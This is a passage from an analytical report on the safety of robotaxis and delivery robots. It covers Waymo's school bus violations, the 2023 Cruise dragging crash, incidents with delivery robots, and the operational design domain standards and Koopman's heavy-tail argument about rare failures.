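Violations continued into the spring. The NTSB is investigating another Waymo car that passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025,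 according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The fact that most of the incidents happened after the update does not show that the update made no difference, because the period after it was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. If NHTSA's incidents run to the end of March 2026, about 16 school weeks followed the update. If 51% of the incidents happened in those 16 weeks, the weekly rate fell by about 41%. If 80% did, the rate more than doubled. Growth in the fleet would make the change in incidents per mile more favorable to Waymo in both cases.

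NHTSA has not released the numbers needed to decide between these cases. Bot Mutiny, an anonymous blog that examined the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the agency withheld the total as confidential. The causes may also have changed. A violation that follows a remote assistant's wrong answer needs a different remedy from one in which the car tries to make way for the bus.

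Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations from the cars' own recordings, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The known violations show that the problem continued after Waymo completed the December 2025 recall.

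### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The most serious known error by a robotaxi after a crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

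In January 2024, Cruise published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the ADS had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after a serious frontal collision but to pull out of traffic after a less serious side impact, so the car pulled over.

The system also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of one of its cameras. The car ended its manoeuvre early because one rear wheel was spinning against her leg at a different speed from the others, which the ADS classified as a wheel sensor fault. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

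This is the clearest example of a harmful fallback, because a manoeuvre meant to reach a safer minimal risk condition caused much of the harm. A perception error triggered it, but Cruise could have limited the damage by making the fallback more cautious. The rule for stopping at floodwater also applies here. If staying in the lane unnecessarily costs $500 on average and dragging someone costs $5 million, the car should stay still whenever the chance that a person is underneath exceeds 500/5,000,500, or 0.01%. After hitting anything that might be a pedestrian, no car could be 99.99% certain that nobody is underneath unless a human checked.

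Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so they would stay stopped after this kind of collision. Its early public statements had described the car braking hard but left out the dragging. Cruise's lawyers found that its staff had tried to show regulators the full video but had not told them about the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback.

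### Blocked fire and police scenes

An emergency scene can combine closed lanes, hand signals, people on foot and vehicles parked at odd angles. Jeanine Nicholson, then San Francisco's fire chief, said in August 2023 that her department had recorded 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. In one case in January, a Cruise car drove towards the hoses at a fire, and firefighters could stop it only by smashing a window.

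These records give details that crash statistics leave out, but they cannot provide a failure rate, because firefighters write them when they have time and nobody counted the scenes that robotaxis passed without trouble. Operators can also dispute the reports. Firefighters reported that in August 2023 two stopped Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise denied this, saying its video showed one car leaving and an open lane beside the other.

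Waymo cars have continued to interfere with emergency responders as the company has grown. TechCrunch found at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to drive a Waymo car out of the way, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role as Fleet Expands* (2026), an AI-written summary of the investigation. The emergencies included a mass shooting in Austin and a wildfire in California. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* also mentions a Waymo car that drove through the middle of a police standoff.

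Two opposite faults occur at such scenes. A car that drives towards a hose or through a standoff has failed to recognise the scene or misjudged it. This is an undetected exit or mishandling, depending on whether the written ODD covers the scene. A car that recognises the scene but stops in the only open lane has a harmful fallback, like the car that blocked the fire engine during the power cut. Making the planner stop more readily reduces the first fault but increases the second. To avoid both, a robotaxi must be able to back up or turn round when a firefighter points, without waiting for a remote assistant.

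## Delivery robots on sidewalks and roads

Sidewalk delivery robots carry meals and groceries at about walking pace. Starship Technologies runs many of its robots on American university campuses, while Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, both based in Los Angeles, mostly use city sidewalks. Because these robots are light and slow, they rarely do much damage by hitting something. They can do more harm by stopping in the wrong place, and stopping is their simplest response to a problem they cannot solve.

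### How failures change at walking pace

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second on dry concrete, with a half-second delay before braking, stops in less than a metre. It can therefore travel along a sidewalk in fog that would force a car to crawl. Crossing a road is harder because the robot has to allow for the speed of traffic. It needs nearly 7 seconds to cross a street 10 metres wide, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 93 metres in that time. At a crossing without signals, a robot that can see only 50 metres cannot be sure that the road will stay clear until it reaches the other side.

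Most of these robots carry their sensors well below an adult's eye level. A parked car can block their view of approaching traffic and hide them from approaching drivers. Many robots have small wheels and cannot climb a full-height kerb, so they need the same ramps as wheelchair users.

Low speed makes remote driving more practical. If video reaches the remote driver half a second late, a robot moves 75 centimetres during the delay, while a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres. Companies use remote staff to different degrees. According to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, human "pilots" can help guide Coco's robots, while Serve's routinely operate autonomously. A company that depends heavily on remote staff risks the kind of overload Waymo had in the San Francisco power cut.

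A delivery robot has nobody on board to notice a problem and call for help, as a robotaxi passenger can, so its operator relies on remote monitoring and on passersby. For this reason, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) requires each robot to display a toll-free number.

### Does low energy make stopping safe?

Coco's head of safety, Carl Hansen, pointed out after a crash in Chicago that its robots travel at only about 5 mph (8 km/h), according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. Speed matters a great deal, because kinetic energy is

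*E = ½mv²*

where *m* is mass and *v* is speed. The table compares a typical robot with other road users and with legal limits. Los Angeles allows sidewalk robots of up to 100 pounds (45 kg) at up to 5 mph. Pennsylvania allows robots of up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without cargo, according to PennDOT's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (2021). The state's speed limits for them are 12 mph in pedestrian areas and 25 mph on roads, according to Vote Smart's *Specifies Provisions for Personal Delivery Devices*.

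| | Mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot | 40 | 1.5 | 45 J |
| Adult walking | 75 | 1.4 | 74 J |
| Los Angeles sidewalk limit | 45 | 2.2 | 113 J |
| Pennsylvania sidewalk limit | 249 | 5.4 | 3.6 kJ |
| Pennsylvania road limit | 249 | 11.2 | 15.6 kJ |
| Car | 2,000 | 11 | 121 kJ |

The car has about 2,700 times as much kinetic energy as the 40 kg robot, which has less than a walking adult. This is a good reason to expect few severe injuries from robots that bump into people. The argument is much weaker in Pennsylvania, where a robot at the sidewalk limit would have about 80 times as much energy as the typical robot.

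The robot's own energy is also a poor measure of the harm it can cause as an obstacle. When a 75 kg adult trips and their centre of mass falls 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 590 J, 13 times the energy of the moving robot. Anthony Jonas turned a corner in Chicago and stumbled over a delivery robot. He told CBS News that he hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches. The flag makes the low robot easier to see, but it also put a hard object at the height of his face as he fell.

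A robot that stops on a kerb ramp can trap someone in the road. If a wheelchair user is halfway across when a robot blocks the ramp ahead, they cannot climb the kerb beside it and have to stay in the road or turn back as the signal changes. The danger then comes from cars, each with 121 kJ of kinetic energy, rather than from the robot, which has 45 J when moving. It would be safer for the robot to keep moving than to stop on the ramp.

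When a train hits a delivery robot, the energy of the collision comes from the train. A passenger train travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, and its driver may not see a knee-high object in time, especially at night. The robot is unlikely to harm people on the train, but debris could hit bystanders, and someone might step onto the track to retrieve the robot.

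A good fallback for a sidewalk robot must therefore move it off ramps, crossings and tracks before it stops. Los Angeles bans robots from waiting on ramps, crosswalks and sidewalk corners. A robot that has broken down cannot move out of the way, and the city gives its operator two hours after notification to deal with it. That wait may be acceptable if the robot is beside a wall, but a robot blocking a ramp can endanger someone within a single change of the traffic lights.

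### What happened on one campus

The most detailed count of encounters comes from Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff, where Starship introduced 30 robots in 2019. For *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022), Gehrke, Russo and colleagues filmed ten busy sites over five days in autumn 2021 and reviewed 187 hours of video, mostly from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

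For each encounter, they measured the time between one party leaving the point where the two paths crossed and the other arriving there. They classified a gap of 1.5 seconds or less as a dangerous conflict, one of up to 3 seconds as a moderate conflict, and one of 3 to 5 seconds as normal. They left out encounters that people started on purpose.

| Gap | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (up to 1.5 s) | 38 | 2 |
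| Moderate (1.5 to 3 s) | 54 | 12 |
| Normal (3 to 5 s) | 77 | 9 |
| Total | 169 | 23 |

Another nine encounters involved other people, such as e-scooter riders. In 12 of the dangerous conflicts, all with pedestrians, the gap was zero, meaning that either the robot and the pedestrian collided or part of the pedestrian's body was directly above the robot. Gehrke and colleagues do not say how many were collisions.

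Encounters were more serious when the robot reached the crossing point first. Of the 95 such encounters with pedestrians, 29% were dangerous, compared with 14% of the 74 in which the pedestrian got there first. In the researchers' statistical model, which also accounts for swerving and direction of travel, a robot arriving first multiplies the odds of a more severe category by about 5.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 1.75). Head-on encounters tended to be milder, probably because people could see the robot coming.

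Path layout also mattered. A site where three paths met the main one had 55 encounters between robots and pedestrians, 14 of them dangerous. The two sites with the most cyclists each had wide paths and a separate bike lane, and neither had any encounters between robots and cyclists.

On average, about four robots passed each site every 15 minutes. If all the sites supplied similar amounts of video, a rough estimate is that the cameras recorded 3,000 robot passes and that one in 75 led to a dangerous conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

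"Dangerous" is probably too strong a word for most of these encounters. The 1.5-second threshold comes from research on cars turning across cyclists' paths. A car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time, but a Starship robot at 4 mph (about 6 km/h) covers less than 3. Two pedestrians often pass that closely without anyone calling it a conflict, and the study includes no count of encounters between pedestrians for comparison.

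Pedestrians swerved in 105 of the 169 encounters, so the robots' record in avoiding collisions on this campus depended partly on walkers who could see them and step aside. All the filming took place in daylight and clear weather, so the study doesn't show how the robots or the pedestrians would manage on ice or in the dark.

There is less evidence from ordinary city streets. In *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023), Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed a pilot in Pittsburgh and noted that few such studies existed. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reviews earlier research, including online surveys, analyses of YouTube videos and experiments in controlled settings. Surveys and videos can reveal kinds of problems that a campus study misses, but people seldom post videos of robots that pass without incident.

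### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

Swerving is harder for someone in a wheelchair. Even on a clear, level sidewalk, where a robot stops can determine whether they can pass. If a robot 60 centimetres wide stops against one edge of a sidewalk 1.5 metres wide, it leaves a gap of 90 centimetres, enough for most wheelchairs. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side, too little for any wheelchair.

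*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes three linked studies on making public robots accessible. The researchers interviewed people with mobility disabilities, discussed the findings with people who build robots, and then brought both groups together in workshops. Citing earlier research, they note that delivery robots struggle with many of the same sidewalk features as disabled people and can become obstacles themselves. Broken paving or a missing ramp that holds up a wheelchair user may also strand a robot, which then makes the spot even harder to pass. Interviews and workshops are good for finding such problems, but they cannot show how often a robot blocks someone's way.

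Blind pedestrians may not know a robot is there until a cane touches it, and they cannot see which side has room to pass. Starship's robots chirp when they are near people. Gehrke and colleagues warn that on busy paths the chirp may come too late for cyclists and wheelchair users, who move faster than walkers. Traffic noise could also mask the sound for blind pedestrians. Los Angeles requires each robot to have a sign in raised letters and Braille, which helps a blind person report the robot, but only after finding it.

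### The train in Miami

At about 8 pm on 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks in Miami. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). He also said that a passing Uber Eats driver had contacted Coco to report the robot's position, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. Nobody was hurt. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) reports that the collision briefly stopped trains on the route. It dates the collision a day later and places it in Fort Lauderdale, which is almost certainly a mistake.

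Coco blamed a rare hardware failure, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*. The company also said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time, and that the robots had been crossing those tracks several times a day. The crossing was therefore inside the robots' operational design domain (ODD). If the motors had failed, no software could have moved the robot to a safer place.

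Staff still had a chance to prevent the collision. If trains pass every 30 minutes and a robot breaks down on the tracks at a random moment, the chance that a train hits it is 50% if it stays there for 15 minutes, but 10% if staff remove it in 3 minutes. Operators therefore need either staff close enough to remove a stalled robot quickly or a route that avoids the tracks.

Coco's monitoring should have shown within seconds that the robot had stopped on a railway. Calling the railway is usually the fastest remedy, because a dispatcher can warn approaching trains and American level crossings post an emergency number. Coco says the initial fault was mechanical, but the 15 minutes that followed suggest that Coco's fallback was also inadequate.

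### Collisions and complaints in Chicago

Chicago has allowed Coco's robots since late 2024 and Serve's since September 2025, under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. The two companies had about 100 robots there in early 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. Serve has since expanded to the South Side, according to a December 2026 CBS News report, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*.

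Much of the public record comes from a petition by a resident, Josh Robertson, which asks the city to pause the programme and release its safety data. The petition's field for describing incidents had more than 1,000 entries by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The most common complaint is obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. In ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, Robertson also reports collisions with people, pets and cyclists.

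The reports are better evidence of what kinds of failure happen than of how often they happen, and counting them does not give an incident rate. People who sign a petition against robots are more likely to report trouble with them, several entries may describe the same event, and nobody has checked most of the entries. Press coverage could also have raised the number of reports even if the robots had not changed. The petition also misses incidents, because most people whom a robot delays for a minute will never have heard of it.

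Robots also shattered two of the city's bus shelters within a week in 2026. Security footage shows a Serve robot rolling straight into a side panel in West Town. Days later, a Coco robot hit a shelter in Old Town. Clean glass is hard for cameras and lidar to detect because most light passes through it, so a perception failure is the most likely explanation. Since bus shelters are common on city sidewalks, both robots probably mishandled a condition inside their ODD.

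Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said the company began making its robots behave differently near bus shelters. This should help wherever the robot knows there is a shelter, but not with a glass door left open across the sidewalk. A short-range ultrasonic sensor would detect both, because sound reflects off glass.

Coco said the crash was the first time one of its robots had hit "a structure like this" in over a million miles of deliveries. One such crash in a million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 4.7 per million miles, or one every 210,000 miles. The claim also excludes collisions with people and the train collision in Miami.

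On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk. The company said a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This was a common-cause failure like the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan, but much smaller. Robots that start from one base in the morning are especially prone to such failures because they are still close together when an error affects them.

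### Snow, ice and floodwater

Popular Science describes two widely shared videos, one of a Coco robot under floodwater in Los Angeles and the other of a robot spinning its wheels in snow. The videos don't show how often such failures happen, but the physics suggests that small robots reach their limits well before cars do.

Take a 40 kg robot with a watertight body and an underside of 0.35 square metres. By the calculation used earlier for a car, it floats when the water reaches

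*40 kg / (1,000 kg/m³ × 0.35 m²) ≈ 0.11 m*

above its underside. The car needed 0.28 metres, and it also has more ground clearance. Gutters fill first in a storm and run past the foot of most kerb ramps, so a robot can meet its deepest water at the moment it tries to cross the road.

Kerb ramps are also a problem on ice. American accessibility standards generally limit their slope to 1 in 12. A robot needs a friction coefficient of at least 1/12, or 0.083, to stay still on a ramp that steep. Ice with a coefficient of 0.1 provides just enough grip, but the coefficient of wet ice can be as low as 0.05, and a robot that stops there will slide into the road. In snow, ploughs often leave a ridge across the bottom of the ramp. A ridge 15 centimetres high stops a robot with small wheels, although a car can drive through it.

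People often rescue stranded robots. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* cites research in Estonia that found people freeing robots from snow, and a study in an American city where some people helped and others walked past. One objection, raised in the Estonian research, is that passers-by are doing unpaid work for a delivery company. Their help also hides failures from an operator that counts only failed deliveries, because a robot that a stranger pushes free in a minute may still deliver on time.

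### Delivery vans on Chinese roads

Driverless delivery vans, such as those made by the Chinese company Neolix, carry no people, like sidewalk robots, but have more in common with robotaxis. They use the road, and their mass and speed make them much more dangerous than sidewalk robots. A loaded van of 1,000 kg travelling at 11 metres per second has about 60 kJ of kinetic energy, half that of the car in the table and over 1,300 times that of the sidewalk robot. The van therefore cannot be assumed to bump into a bin harmlessly, as a small robot can.

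Such a van needs the same fallback as a robotaxi, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end crash. But it has no passenger who might hear an object scraping under the floor or feel the wheels sink into soft ground, and then call for help. Its software has to infer these problems from signals such as wheel speed and motor load, or from cameras aimed at the area around the wheels. The software can also misinterpret these signals. Cruise's robotaxi misread the signal from a spinning wheel while it was dragging a pedestrian.

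### What operators have to report

The federal crash-reporting order for driverless cars applies to motor vehicles, so it generally does not cover sidewalk robots. The federal rule on reporting railway accidents leaves a similar gap, because it requires the railway to report, not the company that owns the robot. After the train collision in Miami, Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the National Transportation Safety Board to ask whether the collision had triggered that rule.

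Pennsylvania has one of the clearer state laws on delivery robots. It lets the transport department require operators to notify the department and local police within 24 hours of any accident that causes injury, death or property damage, according to Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020). Operators of driverless cars in the state have six hours to make a first report. The law classes delivery robots as pedestrians, and PennDOT (2024) confirms that the state's rules for driverless vehicles exclude them. Operators need not report a robot that blocks a ramp for an hour without causing injury or damage.

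The Pennsylvania law requires applicants to promise to stop or restrict their robots during a weather emergency that the state or a municipality has identified. This doesn't cover dangerous weather that arrives before an official alert, as the flood did in the Waymo incident in Atlanta. The state also requires an operator to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of each robot for the first 180 days, after which remote monitoring is enough, according to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*. A company could complete those 180 days between April and September, before its staff had walked beside a robot in snow.

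Los Angeles collects more data. Its 2021 rules require operators to report the number of deliveries, the length and route of each one, and any collision with "any form of traffic or property", though it is unclear whether "traffic" includes pedestrians. The city could use the distances and collisions to calculate a crash rate, which federal regulators cannot do for robotaxis from their own data. However, LADOT treats the data it receives from individual robots as confidential and exempt from public-records requests. Its list of required reports does not mention near misses, blocked ramps or how often remote staff take over.

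In Chicago, permit holders must report injuries, and two city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, according to WBEZ. In December 2025 the city added a category for robot complaints to 311, its service for non-emergency reports. But in May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer found that the few known problems with delivery robots had become public only through lawsuits and residents who collected reports themselves.

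Delivery robots arrived in Glendale, California, without the council's permission, and councillors did not at first know which company ran them, according to *'We had to get out of the way'*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. One councillor said he had seen broken-down robots blocking sidewalks and a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person.

Neither the Los Angeles list nor the Pennsylvania reporting duty includes how long robots spend stationary on ramps and crossings. Of the missing figures, this one would matter most to a wheelchair user. Operators could probably calculate it from records they already keep, by matching each robot's position over time to a map of ramps and crossings. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, so they would need to check some stops against the robots' video.

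## Defining the operating limits and arguing that they are safe

Waymo treated dark traffic signals, hand signals and stopped school buses as conditions its cars could handle, but the cars mishandled all three. To prevent such failures, a developer has to write an operational design domain (ODD) whose limits a car can check, then show that the car is safe everywhere inside them.

### The categories in ISO 34503

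The main international standard for writing an ODD is ISO 34503, which the International Organization for Standardization published in August 2023. It builds on PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution issued in 2020, and keeps the same three top-level categories:

- *Scenery* covers zones, road types, junctions, lanes and the road surface.
- *Environmental conditions* cover weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity.
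- *Dynamic elements* cover other road users and the car's own speed.

Each category branches into narrower ones, down to conditions an engineer can measure. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of this tree, including a rainfall band of 2.5 to 7.6 millimetres an hour. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) argues that so much detail makes systems hard to compare, and proposes a shorter scheme that leaves out wind and temperature. A short description may suit the public, but a car needs measurable limits to determine when to stop.

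ISO 34503 also defines a "target operational domain", the conditions in which an operator wants to run its cars. Brettin and colleagues contrast this with the ODD, the conditions in which the cars are able to run. San Antonio has flash floods, so they belong to the target domain of any robotaxi service there. If the ODD excludes them, the operator needs a plan for when they happen.

An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the car-industry standards body ASAM, offers two modes, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). Restrictive mode treats anything the document leaves out as outside the ODD, and permissive mode treats it as inside. The ODD in the earlier example never mentioned standing water, so the flooded underpass would be outside it only in restrictive mode. Stating the mode would settle many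 arguments about whether an operator omitted a condition or mishandled it. Restrictive mode is safer in principle, but a car can apply it only if it can detect that a condition is unlisted.

### A sample rule for standing water

In ISO 34503, rain is an environmental condition, but water lying on the road is a condition of the road surface and so part of the scenery. A developer who sets limits only for weather could therefore miss the flood from a burst water main. A usable rule for standing water might look like this, with invented figures:

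| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Greatest depth of water along the planned path |
| Threshold | Up to 5 cm is inside the ODD; deeper water, or water of unknown depth, is outside |
| Sensor check | Height of the water surface from lidar, minus the road height stored in the map; cameras look for water that returns no lidar echo |
| Speed condition | At most 40 km/h wherever water may be lying |
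| Action on exit | Stop before the water and out of the traffic lane, turn round, and warn the rest of the fleet |
| Action if already in the water | Reverse out along the path just driven |

The threshold depends on how well the car can measure. Suppose tests show that the car copes with 15 centimetres of water. If the lidar height has a standard error of 3 centimetres and the map height one of 4, and the two errors are independent, the depth estimate has a standard error of

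*√(3² + 4²) = 5 cm*

A threshold of 5 centimetres is then two standard errors below the real limit. With normally distributed errors, a pool 15 centimetres deep would pass the check about 2.3% of the time, and one 25 centimetres deep about 0.003% of the time. These figures no longer hold if the water has washed the road away.

The speed condition follows from the sensor's range. A car needs about 22 metres to stop from 40 km/h on a wet road. If it can estimate the water's depth reliably only within 25 metres, a faster car would reach the water before it could stop.

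The operating limits have to specify whether a car that leaves them should continue in a reduced way or only stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* points out that these two responses require different capabilities to keep working. For example, a car that has to turn around when it reaches water still needs to see behind itself.

ISO 34503 helps with the attribute and the threshold, but ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) states that the standard doesn't cover test procedures or monitoring requirements. A developer could therefore follow the standard without explaining how the car would detect 5 centimetres of water. Writing the ODD as code helps with testing. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* describes how a program can check whether a test scenario lies within the limits and generate new test cases from them.

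Public descriptions of an ODD can be much vaguer. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission about its January 2026 passenger safety plan describes an expansion of its ODD to cover more of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The description specifies where the cars may go but not how much water they may drive through.

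### Why no list is complete

An ODD with ten attributes, each with five possible values, has

*5¹⁰ = 9,765,625*

combinations. Simulating one combination a minute would take a single computer over 18 years. But a thousand computers could finish in a week, and many combinations, such as snow at 30°C, never occur.

Engineers can also avoid testing every combination if most failures depend on only two attributes, such as darkness and rain. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to test. A single test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

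Attributes that nobody thought to list are a harder problem, because they don't appear in the 9.8 million. An ODD could list every kind of weather and junction but omit how many other cars are waiting for remote help, and testing the listed attributes more thoroughly would not reveal the omission. The list also goes out of date. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that the range of traffic situations can be infinite and changes over time. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) concludes that requirements and tests for open roads are necessarily incomplete. Developers can therefore reduce the remaining risk but not eliminate it.

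Even a list of the right objects can miss how they relate. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If the person is a road worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round, although the objects are the same in both cases.

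### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers usually respond to an unfamiliar situation by fixing the fault it exposed and resuming driving. Phil Koopman argues that this may hardly reduce the total risk if such situations have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that there are a great many kinds and each is very rare.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

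If a kind of surprise happens *λ* times per mile, the chance of not seeing it in *n* miles is exp(−*λn*). If engineers perfectly fix every kind they see, the expected rate of surprises after *n* miles is

*R(n) = Σ λᵢ exp(−λᵢn)*

where the sum runs over all the kinds. The table shows the average distance between surprises, 1/*R*. The last row is an added case in which half the risk comes from 50 of the commoner kinds and half from 50,000 of the rarer ones.

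| Kinds of surprise | Before any fixes (miles) | After 1 billion test miles | After 10 billion test miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 commoner kinds | 1 million | 22 billion | Practically infinite |
| 100,000 rarer kinds | 1 million | 1.01 million | 1.11 million |
| Half the risk from each | 1 million | 2.02 million | 2.21 million |

In the mixed case, the distance between surprises doubles over the first billion miles but grows by less than 10% over the next nine billion. A developer that saw the early improvement could easily expect it to continue.

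The calculation optimistically assumes that every fix works. Koopman questions this assumption in a newer essay, citing a report that Austin's school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that when one neural network learns the whole driving task, it is hard to find the training data that will remove an unwanted behavior.

Nobody has shown that surprises on real roads follow such a distribution, which is the weak point of the argument. Koopman's 2018 slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". Operators could use their own records to test whether they do. Engineers would sort the surprises into kinds, then work out what share of the surprises belong to a kind that has occurred only once. That share estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. After a billion miles, it would be almost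 zero in Koopman's first world and about 99% in his second. The result would depend partly on how finely the engineers sort, for example whether they count a flooded car park and a flooded road as one kind.

A heavy tail of rare surprises also limits how fast a fleet can improve, but it doesn't limit how safe the fleet is initially. Waymo's injury crash rate is already far below the human benchmark, so the rare surprises its cars have encountered may add little to their overall risk, at least in the conditions in which they drive.

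Waymo's best-documented failures don't look much like a heavy tail of rare events either. They involved floods, road works, school buses and power cuts, which would all appear on a sensible list of urban hazards. Koopman would still call them edge cases, because he counts any mistake without an equipment defect as one. The claim that edge cases are the problem is then true by definition, whether or not they are rare.

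### Ways to limit the tail

A developer can set limits well inside what the car can handle. Koopman's 2018 slides recommend a simple, separate program that checks whether the car is inside a deliberately small safe region and triggers a safety response when it leaves. Closing the service at the first flood warning applies the same idea to a fleet. This approach works for surprises that come with something measurable, such as heavy rain, but it wouldn't have prevented a car from passing a school bus on a clear, dry morning.

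Developers can also choose their tests so that rare dangers come up more often. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from a Norwegian certification company, gives the example of a car following another that brakes abruptly. Suppose abrupt braking occurs in 1 in 10,000 ordinary drives and causes a collision in 20% of them. In 10,000 random simulations, the expected number of collisions is 0.2. If the tester makes the leading car brake abruptly in half of the simulations, there will be about 1,000 collisions. Abrupt braking is now 5,000 times too common, so each collision counts as 1/5,000 of one. The estimated risk is

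*(1,000 / 5,000) / 10,000 = 1 in 50,000*

which is the correct answer, and far more precise than 10,000 random simulations could give. However, the tester has to know about abrupt braking and how often it happens. Koopman's objection to simulation is that it "only tests things you have thought of".

The most hopeful reply is that a good fix solves more than one problem. In Koopman's second world, driving a billion miles would reveal about 1,000 kinds of surprise. If fixing each one also fixed 50 unseen kinds, without overlap, the distance between surprises would roughly double instead of growing by 1%. Koopman grants in the abstract *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help.

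Opinions differ on how far such generalisation can go. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems differ too much for a fix to one to solve the rest. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that learning slows down for rare scenarios, and conjectures that deep networks do even worse. Mobileye sells driving systems, so it has a commercial interest in which approach wins. The *Fail2Drive* tests described earlier provide more direct evidence. The strongest models coped much better with unfamiliar causes than with situations that called for an unusual action, so models may generalise better to an unfamiliar animal in the road than to a road on which the car has to do something new.

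Koopman's own answer is remote assistance, which he thinks robotaxis will need for a long time. It works only if the car can detect when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and has the time and controls to resolve the problem, and the assistant's mistakes are rare enough. The first condition is hard to meet because trained models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### ISO 21448: hazards without a fault

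The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, whose current edition dates from 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even when a system works as designed.

The San Antonio flood shows the chain of events that engineers trace under ISO 21448. The *triggering condition* was a flooded lane on a fast road. The *functional insufficiency* was a planner that could slow for such water without stopping. Together they led to a *hazardous behaviour*, driving into the water, without any component having to break. The behaviour became harmful because the water was deep and moving.

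ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones to deal with as well. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that the developer must also show there is enough reason to be confident that the remaining unknown scenarios won't violate its criteria for acceptable risk. The heavy-tail argument challenges this last step, because in Koopman's second world 99% of the hazardous scenarios are still unknown after a billion miles.

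*Toward a Harmonized Approach* proposes judging risk both by statistics for the whole system and by performance in particular scenarios. A fleet can do well on only one of these measures. Waymo's overall injury rate, for example, compares well with that of human drivers, but its cars still passed stopped school buses after the recall.

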